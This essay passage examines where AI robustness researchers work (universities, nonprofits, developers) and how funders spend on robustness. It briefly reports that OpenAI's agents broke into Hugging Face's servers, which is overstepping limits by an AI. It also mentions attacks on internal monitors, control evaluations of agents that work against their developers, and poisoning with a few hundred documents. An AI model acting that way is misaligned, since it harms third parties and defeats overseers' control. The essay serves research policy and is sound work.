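Live traffic is the hardest resource to replace. Public data such as WildChat is good enough to rule out a classifier that refuses 5% of requests, but not to choose between two good ones.

Academics could also gather their own traffic. WildChat did this by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. A university could run a similar service on an open-weight model and record what an experimental classifier would have blocked, without blocking anything. Its users would differ from a company's customers, and few criminals would volunteer, so the service would be better for measuring mistaken refusals than for studying misuse.

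Open training pipelines are a better substitute. Pythia was enough for much of the poisoning study, and *Deep Ignorance* trained its own models to test data filtering. The main limit is size. Outsiders can show that an effect holds from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, but someone with a larger budget has to check whether it holds in larger models.

A secondment avoids these problems by moving the researcher instead of the data. Rando's work on the poisoning study and Sizhe Chen's work at Meta and Berkeley both resembled secondments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper listed by GovAI, argues that embedded assessments can examine in more depth the risks that depend on a company's internal systems. Government testers have started similar work. In July 2026, UK AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors.

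A visiting researcher usually needs the host's permission to publish and loses access on leaving. The researcher and host could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which figures the researcher will publish, whatever the result. Anthropic's nuclear classifier would be a good place to try this. A visitor with the right security clearance could read a random sample of the conversations it flagged and report how many were harmless, which nobody outside Anthropic can currently check.

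## Choosing between a university, a nonprofit and a developer

A researcher who wants to work on a closed model's training or live traffic can also take a job with the developer. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote many of the attack studies described so far, joined Anthropic in March 2025 and published his reasons. Few job candidates have his options, but his account is still useful because he compared a company with a nonprofit and a university, and had already worked for another developer.

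### Carlini's reasons

Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in 2018, straight after his doctorate. Google later merged the group into DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default and that scientific papers should not contain publicity or legal hedging, but he thought DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs. He had kept publishing only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

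He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and kept the details of his complaints private, so readers can't judge whether the rules were unreasonable. But his long list of papers would have given a job applicant the impression that DeepMind let people publish freely. An applicant would learn more by asking current staff which papers the company had delayed or stopped.

Carlini considered starting a security nonprofit, and had several potential funders for it. He also briefly thought about applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. He could leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone else, whereas he would have felt obliged to stay at a nonprofit or a university for at least two or three years.

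His second reason supports the opposite conclusion for someone who is better at supervising students than at writing code. His third reason depends on being able to leave the company and find another job. A famous researcher can do that, but an assistant professor who gives up a tenure-track post may never get another, especially if the company keeps her work unpublished.

Before leaving one large company for another, Carlini spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, his new employer, from co-founders to junior researchers. They told him that the company publishes safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but doesn't publish its work on training the best models or designing products. Robustness research belongs to both categories, because a classifier is both a safety measure and part of a product. Carlini acknowledged that he had received "some special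 treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances, so a new graduate would be safer getting them in writing.

### After the planned year

Carlini had committed to one year at Anthropic. He was still there in April 2026, when Wilson and Gray interviewed him for *Feature Interview: Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic* (2026) about using AI to find and exploit software flaws. He had recently demonstrated Claude Opus 4.6 doing this to popular open-source projects. Much of his public work had moved from attacking models to demonstrating their hacking abilities.

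He has also kept publishing with people outside the company, including on *The Attacker Moves Second*, and he has still talked about the harm that products like Anthropic's could do since joining. In November 2025, Willison quoted him warning that criminals could have language models read every file on a victim's computer and write a personalized blackmail letter.

Mythos is the clearest example of early influence. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* describes Carlini testing the model in February 2026, just after Anthropic made it available internally. The company's experts warned that it could hack the systems beneath most modern computing, and in April Anthropic released it only to a group of partners. An academic could not have run those tests in February. But other experts also gave warnings, and Anthropic might have restricted the model without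 Carlini.

By June, after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, he was reported to be one of three employees meeting Commerce Department officials. JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington* describes him as helping to persuade the government that the models were safe enough to restore. He may well have been right, and some experts outside the company also thought the jailbreak was minor. But officials had a reason to discount his opinion because he worked for Anthropic, and they wouldn't have had that reason if he had taken the university job.

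### How the workplaces compare

The table describes typical conditions, which vary a lot between organisations and between junior and senior staff.

| | University | Nonprofit | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Usually outputs only | Outputs, plus whatever a contract allows | Potentially everything, depending on the team |
| Compute | Enough for many attacks on open models, seldom for pretraining | Depends on funders | The most, though other teams compete for it |
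| Pay | Usually lowest | Usually in between | Highest, often including shares |
| Publishing | Researcher decides, unless she signed an access agreement | Organisation decides, within its contracts | Company decides |
| Choice of problem | Whatever she can get funded | Whatever fits the mission | Whatever fits the company's priorities |
| Teaching | Part of the job | Some mentoring | Some mentoring |
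| Reversibility | Easy to leave, hard to re-enter | Founders owe donors a few years | Easy to leave, but possibly at a financial cost |

No university can match what companies pay the most sought-after people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Google spent more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, and that he then left for OpenAI. According to the same article, top researchers also consider computing power, a company's chances of leading the field and whether they trust its leaders. These are extreme cases, and Shazeer is known for designing models rather than attacking them.

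Shares can make a job harder to leave than Carlini's two-month example suggests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his shares when he resigned in September 2026 to warn about the risks of AI. Researchers who want to stay free to resign should find out before signing what they would lose by leaving early, and avoid spending as if they already had the money from their shares.

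### How many academics have left

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, has nine authors from both universities and industry. Carlini, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin worked at Google Brain. Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry were at MIT, and Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber were at the University of Tübingen.

At least three of the five academics later worked for companies. Madry and Tsipras went to OpenAI, and Athalye co-founded the start-up Cleanlab. Brendel went on to lead a group at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen. Papernot moved the other way, from Google to the University of Toronto. Goodfellow left Google for Apple and later returned, and Carlini went to Anthropic.

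Three out of five is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The five were also not a random sample, since they had written a well-known guide with Google employees, which gave companies good reason to recruit them. The count also doesn't distinguish between leaving a university for good and going on leave, as Madry did when he went from MIT to OpenAI.

New AI PhDs have shifted from academia towards industry. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, using a survey of departments in the United States and Canada, found that about 41% went into industry in 2011 and about 42% into academia. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%. These figures cover all of AI and only first jobs, so they don't show how many robustness professors have left.

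In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented a large movement of AI professors out of North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Afterwards, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The explanation that best fitted the evidence was that these students had learned less about AI. That would matter just as much for students who later attack or defend models, although start-ups are an odd measure of what robustness research might lose.

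### Influence inside and criticism outside

When a researcher moves from a university to a developer, the developer gains only the difference between her and the person it would otherwise have hired. The university loses only the difference between her and her replacement, so the value of the move depends partly on which employer would find her harder to replace. Developers attract many able applicants, whereas few academics seem to carry out adaptive attacks on published defences. This is a good argument for researchers with that skill to stay at a university.

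If she joined a developer, she could still judge a university's defence impartially, as the developers' employees who worked on *The Attacker Moves Second* did. The public would mainly lose her independent opinion of her new employer and of its competitors, who could dismiss her criticism as self-interested.

The loss of teaching is easier to overlook because it takes years to appear. A professor who supervises five doctoral students at a time, each for five years, will train about 20 over two decades. Some of them would probably join developers, so a company that hires their supervisor may reduce its own future supply of staff. People outside universities face a similar choice. The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* reports that Karpathy put off his education work to join Anthropic in May 2026, though he plans to return to it.

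Yoshua Bengio's open letter of 8 October, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), goes much further than asking some people to stay in universities. He accepts that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

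Bengio's argument is especially strong for robustness research, because better safeguards often allow a company to release a more capable model, as with Fable 5. Someone who thinks the models shouldn't exist may therefore be helping to release them by making them harder to misuse. But leaving a developer doesn't avoid the problem, because companies also use defences that outsiders publish, such as probes. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to choose independent testing than to build the same classifier somewhere else.

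Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in the month of his letter. His interest in recruiting doesn't make his advice wrong, and at least some people who follow it could find a well-funded place to work.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains why he moved in the opposite direction to Carlini, who wanted to change models before release. Benton left Anthropic for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, because he thinks that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that governments won't restrain the companies while the public can't see what happens inside them. He wants to change the companies' incentives and show that independent checks are possible. He will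 still need the companies to give METR access, but as a former insider he knows what to ask for.

### Speaking as an employee

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports the company's first statement, in which it accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

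The researchers replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its own agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

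OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what the three had shared.

Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether it treated them fairly. Even if they broke a reasonable rule, other employees may have become more afraid to answer an evaluator's questions, as the letter says they feared. Anyone whose job includes dealing with outside testers should ask for written rules on what they may share, with whom, and who can approve an exception.

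Some employees do criticise their companies openly. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Key staff who stayed had not publicly agreed like this after previous resignations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But Hubinger was giving an opinion, whereas the OpenAI dispute was about information. A robustness researcher's most important criticism may be a specific weakness in a safeguard, which a company has much better grounds for keeping secret.

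Leaving for a nonprofit doesn't necessarily end this kind of caution. When Joe Carlsmith moved from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had shown the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it.

### Jobs that combine the two

Some researchers avoid making a permanent choice, and a fellowship is the easiest way for a student or recent graduate to do this. Anthropic's Fellows Program, announced in 2024, pays people from outside the company to spend several months on safety research with its staff as mentors. Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, and aim to publish a paper. They also gain contacts, but seldom get the classifier scores or customer traffic available to employees. The training programme MATS offers mentoring without tying a student to a single developer.

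Joint posts, like those of Javier Rando and Sizhe Chen, can provide deeper access. But researchers who hold them aren't independent of the company, even when they publish under their university affiliation. Zico Kolter, for example, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and sits on OpenAI's board, so readers need to know both roles when he discusses OpenAI's safeguards.

Academics can also write a paper with a developer's employees without joining the company. They keep their teaching and other projects, and their co-authors run any experiments that need the company's private systems. The company may still want to approve the paper before it is published.

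A sabbatical or other leave suits an established professor best. She can work inside a developer for a year or two and return with a better idea of which problems matter. She can also refuse an unreasonable publication rule more easily than someone who resigned to take the job, because her university is holding her post. But her doctoral students may not be able to wait, and a department that lets several supervisors leave at once has to find replacements for them.

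## How funders have spent money on robustness

Academics who stay at universities usually need grants to pay doctoral students and rent computing. Government agencies, philanthropists and AI developers have all funded outside robustness research, with amounts ranging from $200,000 for one professor to millions for a team. Funding totals can overstate spending on robustness, because funders often award less than they announce and most of the money is for AI safety in general.

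### From altered images to language models

The US military's research agency, DARPA, started the GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) programme in 2019. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and argued that existing defences protected only against attacks specified in advance. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team in what Intel called a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

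Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded similar work at universities. Ten of its grants, mostly from around 2021 and 2022, total about $4.6 million. The largest was $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry at MIT, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists another of the ten, $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. The other eight ranged from $200,000 to about $343,000.

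Robustness grants have covered different problems. Open Philanthropy funded Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon to study inputs designed to make models fail. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, Robin Jia's $320,000 grant also covered how models handle data unlike their training data, a problem that can arise without an attacker.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used an even broader definition. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, it asked for systems robust to "extreme events" and for ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. The projects ExecutiveGov describes are about making learning algorithms, including reinforcement learning, safe in general, not about resisting attackers.

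By 2025 Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in language models. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It grouped five of these under adversarial machine learning: jailbreaks, backdoors, unlearning, alternatives to adversarial training, and "control evaluations", which test whether monitoring can contain AI agents that work against their developers. Open Philanthropy's reason was that existing training methods had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals.

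The adversary in that call is often the model itself. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in inputs that might accidentally trigger bad behaviour during ordinary use. A proposal to study how criminals jailbreak chatbots could fit the call less well than the word "jailbreaks" suggests.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan written with guidance from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also focuses on deliberate attackers. Robustness is one of its three priorities and covers poisoned training data, attackers that adapt, groups of agents, models that keep learning after release, and better benchmarks. DARPA argues that attacks have moved beyond small changes to data, and that an attacking AI could probe a system thousands of times a second. It adds that guaranteeing clean data from the internet is probably impossible, and that a small, constant number of poisoned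 files can be enough to compromise a model, as the 250-document study found.

DARPA expects to fund several university projects a year through AI Forge, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. It received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their capabilities, so many interested groups will probably not get funding.

DARPA still funds work on GARD's old subject as well as on language models. Its SABER programme, launched in 2025, attacks the AI in battlefield systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and limits the programme to "discriminative AI", which classifies inputs instead of generating text. DARPA now wants tests on realistic equipment because, it explains, researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data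 and could see inside the model.

### Money announced and money awarded

The UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme shows how far awards can differ from an announced budget. *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024) reported an original budget of £8.5 million. The institute then awarded about £4 million to 20 projects, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). It planned further rounds, so it may award the rest later. The scheme also covered AI's effects on hospitals, energy grids and other systems, which is mostly not robustness research.

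The institute's Challenge Fund is closer to the subject because it covers attempts to bypass safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund is worth £5 million. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to AI Security Institute's *Grants*, so it could support 25 projects at the maximum grant. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a much larger sum, over £27 million for more than 60 projects, but that money is for making models act as people intend. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of it, according to the UK government.

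Developers also helped set up a fund, which Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes as a pool of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, only two of the 11 projects are mainly about attacking models: FAR.AI's study of a "safety-adversary gap" and Faculty AI's automated red-teaming for biological risks. Most of the others measure what AI can do or how agents behave.

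Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, at first deliberately excluded much robustness research. In *SAFE-AI* (2024), it declined to fund red-teaming by people or software, which it considered good engineering but not basic science. It also ruled out new defensive training methods and research on catastrophic misuse, but welcomed work on mathematical certificates of robustness.

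Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Three of the 27 titles in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* are clearly about attacks. They cover why attacks transfer between models, how to defend agents that operate computers, and how to formalise defences against prompt injection. Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) has three aims: understanding misalignment, improving measurement and overseeing very capable systems. It discusses robustness under these aims but not under a separate heading.

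In the table, a dash means that the funder has given no figure.

| Programme | Years | Announced | Awarded | What counted as robustness | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, university grants | About 2021–22 | – | $4.6 million in ten grants | Mostly inputs designed to fool models | Academics at eight US universities |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | 2025 | About $40 million | – | One of five groups of topics | – |
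| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–24 | – | $10.9 million in 2023 | Extreme events and anomalies; wider safety | 11 projects |
| DARPA, GARD | 2019–24 | – | – | Altered inputs that fool classifiers | Intel and Georgia Tech, among others |
| DARPA, SABER | From 2025 | – | $3.9 million to one company | Attacks on battlefield AI | BAE Systems, among others |
| DARPA and partners, AI Forge | From 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | – | One of three priorities | Universities |
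| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety | 2024–25 | £8.5 million | About £4 million | Little; wider safety | 20 projects |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | From 2025 | £5 million | – | Safeguards, among other topics | Universities and nonprofits |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | From 2025 | – | Over £27 million | Little; wider safety | Over 60 projects |
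| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | From 2023 | Over $10 million | Over $5 million in its second round | About two projects in 11 | Universities, nonprofits and companies |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | From 2025 | – | $10 million | About three projects in 27 | Mostly academics |

Part of NSF's $10.9 million is probably philanthropic, because Open Philanthropy gave the agency $5 million to pass on through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

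The BAE Systems figure comes from Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). That contract and Open Philanthropy's ten university grants come to about $8.5 million for plainly robustness-related work. University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* reports a more recent Coefficient Giving award for training language models to resist manipulation. The true total is higher, because GARD's budget is missing and some of the broader programmes also paid for robustness.

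A grant can also go mostly unspent for more than a year. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* records a $200,000 grant to Chaowei Xiao in August 2022. About a year and a half later, he moved to the University of Wisconsin and took the unspent $180,707 with him.

### What the money produced

Funders tend to report what their grantees made, but seldom whether the results were better than they would have been without the grant. For example, DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a DARPA official, Matt Turek, assessing his own agency's GARD programme. He said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

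Armory, public software for testing defences, is the easiest of GARD's products to check. DARPA (2021) describes it as a way to run the same defence against known attacks under varied conditions. It makes tests easier to repeat, but it doesn't replace an adaptive attack.

The AI Safety Fund has helped produce useful tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum describes in *Latest from the FMF*. That benchmark measures whether a model could help someone do dangerous virology. It doesn't measure robustness, because a very capable model can be either easy or hard to jailbreak.

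Open Philanthropy's early grants look good in hindsight. The organization gave $330,000 each to David Wagner at Berkeley, who later co-wrote the SecAlign paper on prompt injection, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the 2023 transfer study. Both moved from images to language models, so funding researchers may have been wiser than funding a narrow topic. However, both were already established professors and might have done this work with other money.

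A funder could learn more by comparing its grantees with applicants it narrowly rejected. In its second round, the AI Safety Fund rejected at least eight proposals for each one it accepted, so it should have enough near misses for this comparison. The funder could check how many of each group's defences survived an independent adaptive attack and whether anyone used them, instead of counting papers.

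### Judging a proposal

The earlier five-question test for choosing a problem was meant to show whether an outsider can do the work. A funder also has to ask what its money would change.

Would a developer do it anyway? If a result is worth V and there is a probability p that a developer would produce and publish an equally good one, the grant adds about:

(1 − p) × V

If p is the probability that a project would happen without the grant, a project with p = 0.8 has to be four and a half times as valuable as one with p = 0.1 to deserve the same grant. p is probably high for tuning a company's own classifier. The UK Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise occur, but applicants have a strong incentive to say this about their own projects, so a funder should also ask people who work on safeguards at developers whether the work would happen anyway.

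If the work needs to be independent, a developer's version isn't equally good, and p is lower than it looks. The funder should also check applicants' connections. Kolter, one of Schmidt Sciences' grantees, is on OpenAI's board, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That matters little for a study of why attacks transfer, but it would make him an awkward choice to rank OpenAI's safeguards against a rival's.

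If a project depends on a developer's classifier scores, a friendly email from one of the developer's employees is not enough to secure access. The funder can ask for a signed agreement, or release only the first part of the money until one exists. Payment terms can also exclude good applicants. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears once a project meets its milestones, which is hard on a small nonprofit with no savings.

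Before paying, the funder should check whether the results will be public by reading any confidentiality agreement and asking which results the team will publish even if the developer dislikes them. The team should at least be free to say whether the defence failed.

Funders can ask whether a proposed defence has a route to use, such as an engineer at a developer who has agreed to try it or a widely used program that could include it. Basic research doesn't need a named user, but researchers should be able to explain what others would learn from it. Schmidt Sciences lists common weaknesses in proposals, including vague promises to "explore" something, benchmarks with no argument that they measure the right thing, and no explanation of what a failure would teach. A robustness team can address the last weakness by fixing its attack budget in advance, so that even an unsuccessful attack shows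 how much effort the defence withstood.

### Two invented budgets of $1 million

Suppose a funder with $1 million to spend over two years has two applicants, one who wants to check published defences and one who wants to build a new defence. The figures are invented.

| Cost | Checking defences | Building a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers at $140,000 a year each | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Computing and model queries | $100,000 | $250,000 |
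| Paid testers | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Engineering, publication and travel | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Overheads | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Overheads are just under Schmidt Sciences' limit of 10% of the other costs. If the university charged 55% instead, only about $645,000 would be left for the research.

At three checks per researcher-year, as in the comparative advantage example, the first team would check 12 defences for about $83,000 each. At $100 an hour, its testers could spend about 167 hours on each defence. That is a serious test of an academic defence, though far less than the estimated 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's production-grade classifiers. Computing is a minor cost, since running the GCG attack on one model for each defence would cost about $17,000 in total, at the earlier estimate of $1,440 each.

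The second team needs more computing because it has to train models, often several times. Its $250,000 would pay for many rounds of fine-tuning but only five pretraining runs of the size described earlier, at $44,000 each. If the defence involved filtering training data, each test would need a matched pair of runs, so the team could afford only two tests.

If one in ten such projects produced a defence that survived adaptive attacks and that a developer then used, each success would cost $10 million, the price of 120 checks. A defence used on the scale of Google's probes might well be worth that, but one that only improved a score on an old benchmark would not. The first team is the safer choice because people learn something from almost every check, whether the defence breaks or holds.

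The second budget includes $50,000 for testers, enough for 500 hours of attacks, but the inventors would choose the testers and could stop them early. The funder could easily fix this by keeping that money and paying the checking team to attack the finished defence.

### Would developers pay anyway?

Some people think robustness research should get less charitable and public money, because developers already have commercial reasons to fund it. A company can't sell an agent that handles bank accounts if any web page can hijack it, and Anthropic lost the use of its best public model for nearly three weeks because of one jailbreak. Developers also have the traffic, computing power and staff. If a foundation pays for a better classifier that a company would have built next year, the foundation has mainly saved the company money. On this view, funders should support work on problems whose solutions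 nobody can sell.

DARPA and Schmidt Sciences both argue that the market leaves gaps in research. DARPA says that companies neglect national security problems because they lack "immediate commercial payoff". Schmidt Sciences says that commercial incentives are often weaker for basic safety research than for better products. Both arguments are plausible, but each funder is justifying its own programme, and neither gives figures for what developers spend. DARPA also chose AI Forge's research challenges with the help of a workshop attended by eight frontier AI companies, which could have steered public money towards work those companies wanted done.

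Developers spend heavily on weapons safeguards, as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's $50,000 bounty show, but one argument is that they probably still spend less than the danger would justify. Prompt injection harms a developer's paying customers, so the developer bears much of the loss if it fails to prevent these attacks. If someone uses a jailbreak to make a weapon, the victims are mostly strangers, and the developer bears only a small part of the harm unless a court or government makes it pay.

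Developers have even less reason to fund public comparisons and criticism of themselves. A ranking like FAR.AI's helps customers, governments and competitors, but a company that funded one and came last would be paying for bad publicity. The top-ranked company would gladly pay, but readers would then have a reason to doubt the ranking. The jailbreak bounties fit this pattern, since companies pay outsiders to find flaws but use confidentiality terms to control what becomes public.

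The AI Safety Fund is some evidence that developers will pay for outside scrutiny. Its first round of grants funded tests of frontier models, including red-teaming, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. But the companies shared the cost with philanthropists, and the fund had made only two rounds of grants more than two years after they announced it. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until 2025. When Meridian announced that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over the fund.

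The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a proposal to build another classifier for a closed chatbot, unless the applicants have an idea that developers are unlikely to try. It does little to justify cutting independent tests and public comparisons. Foundations and governments need not pay for all of these. Developers could provide money while letting people who don't work for them choose the projects, and give up any right to approve the results.
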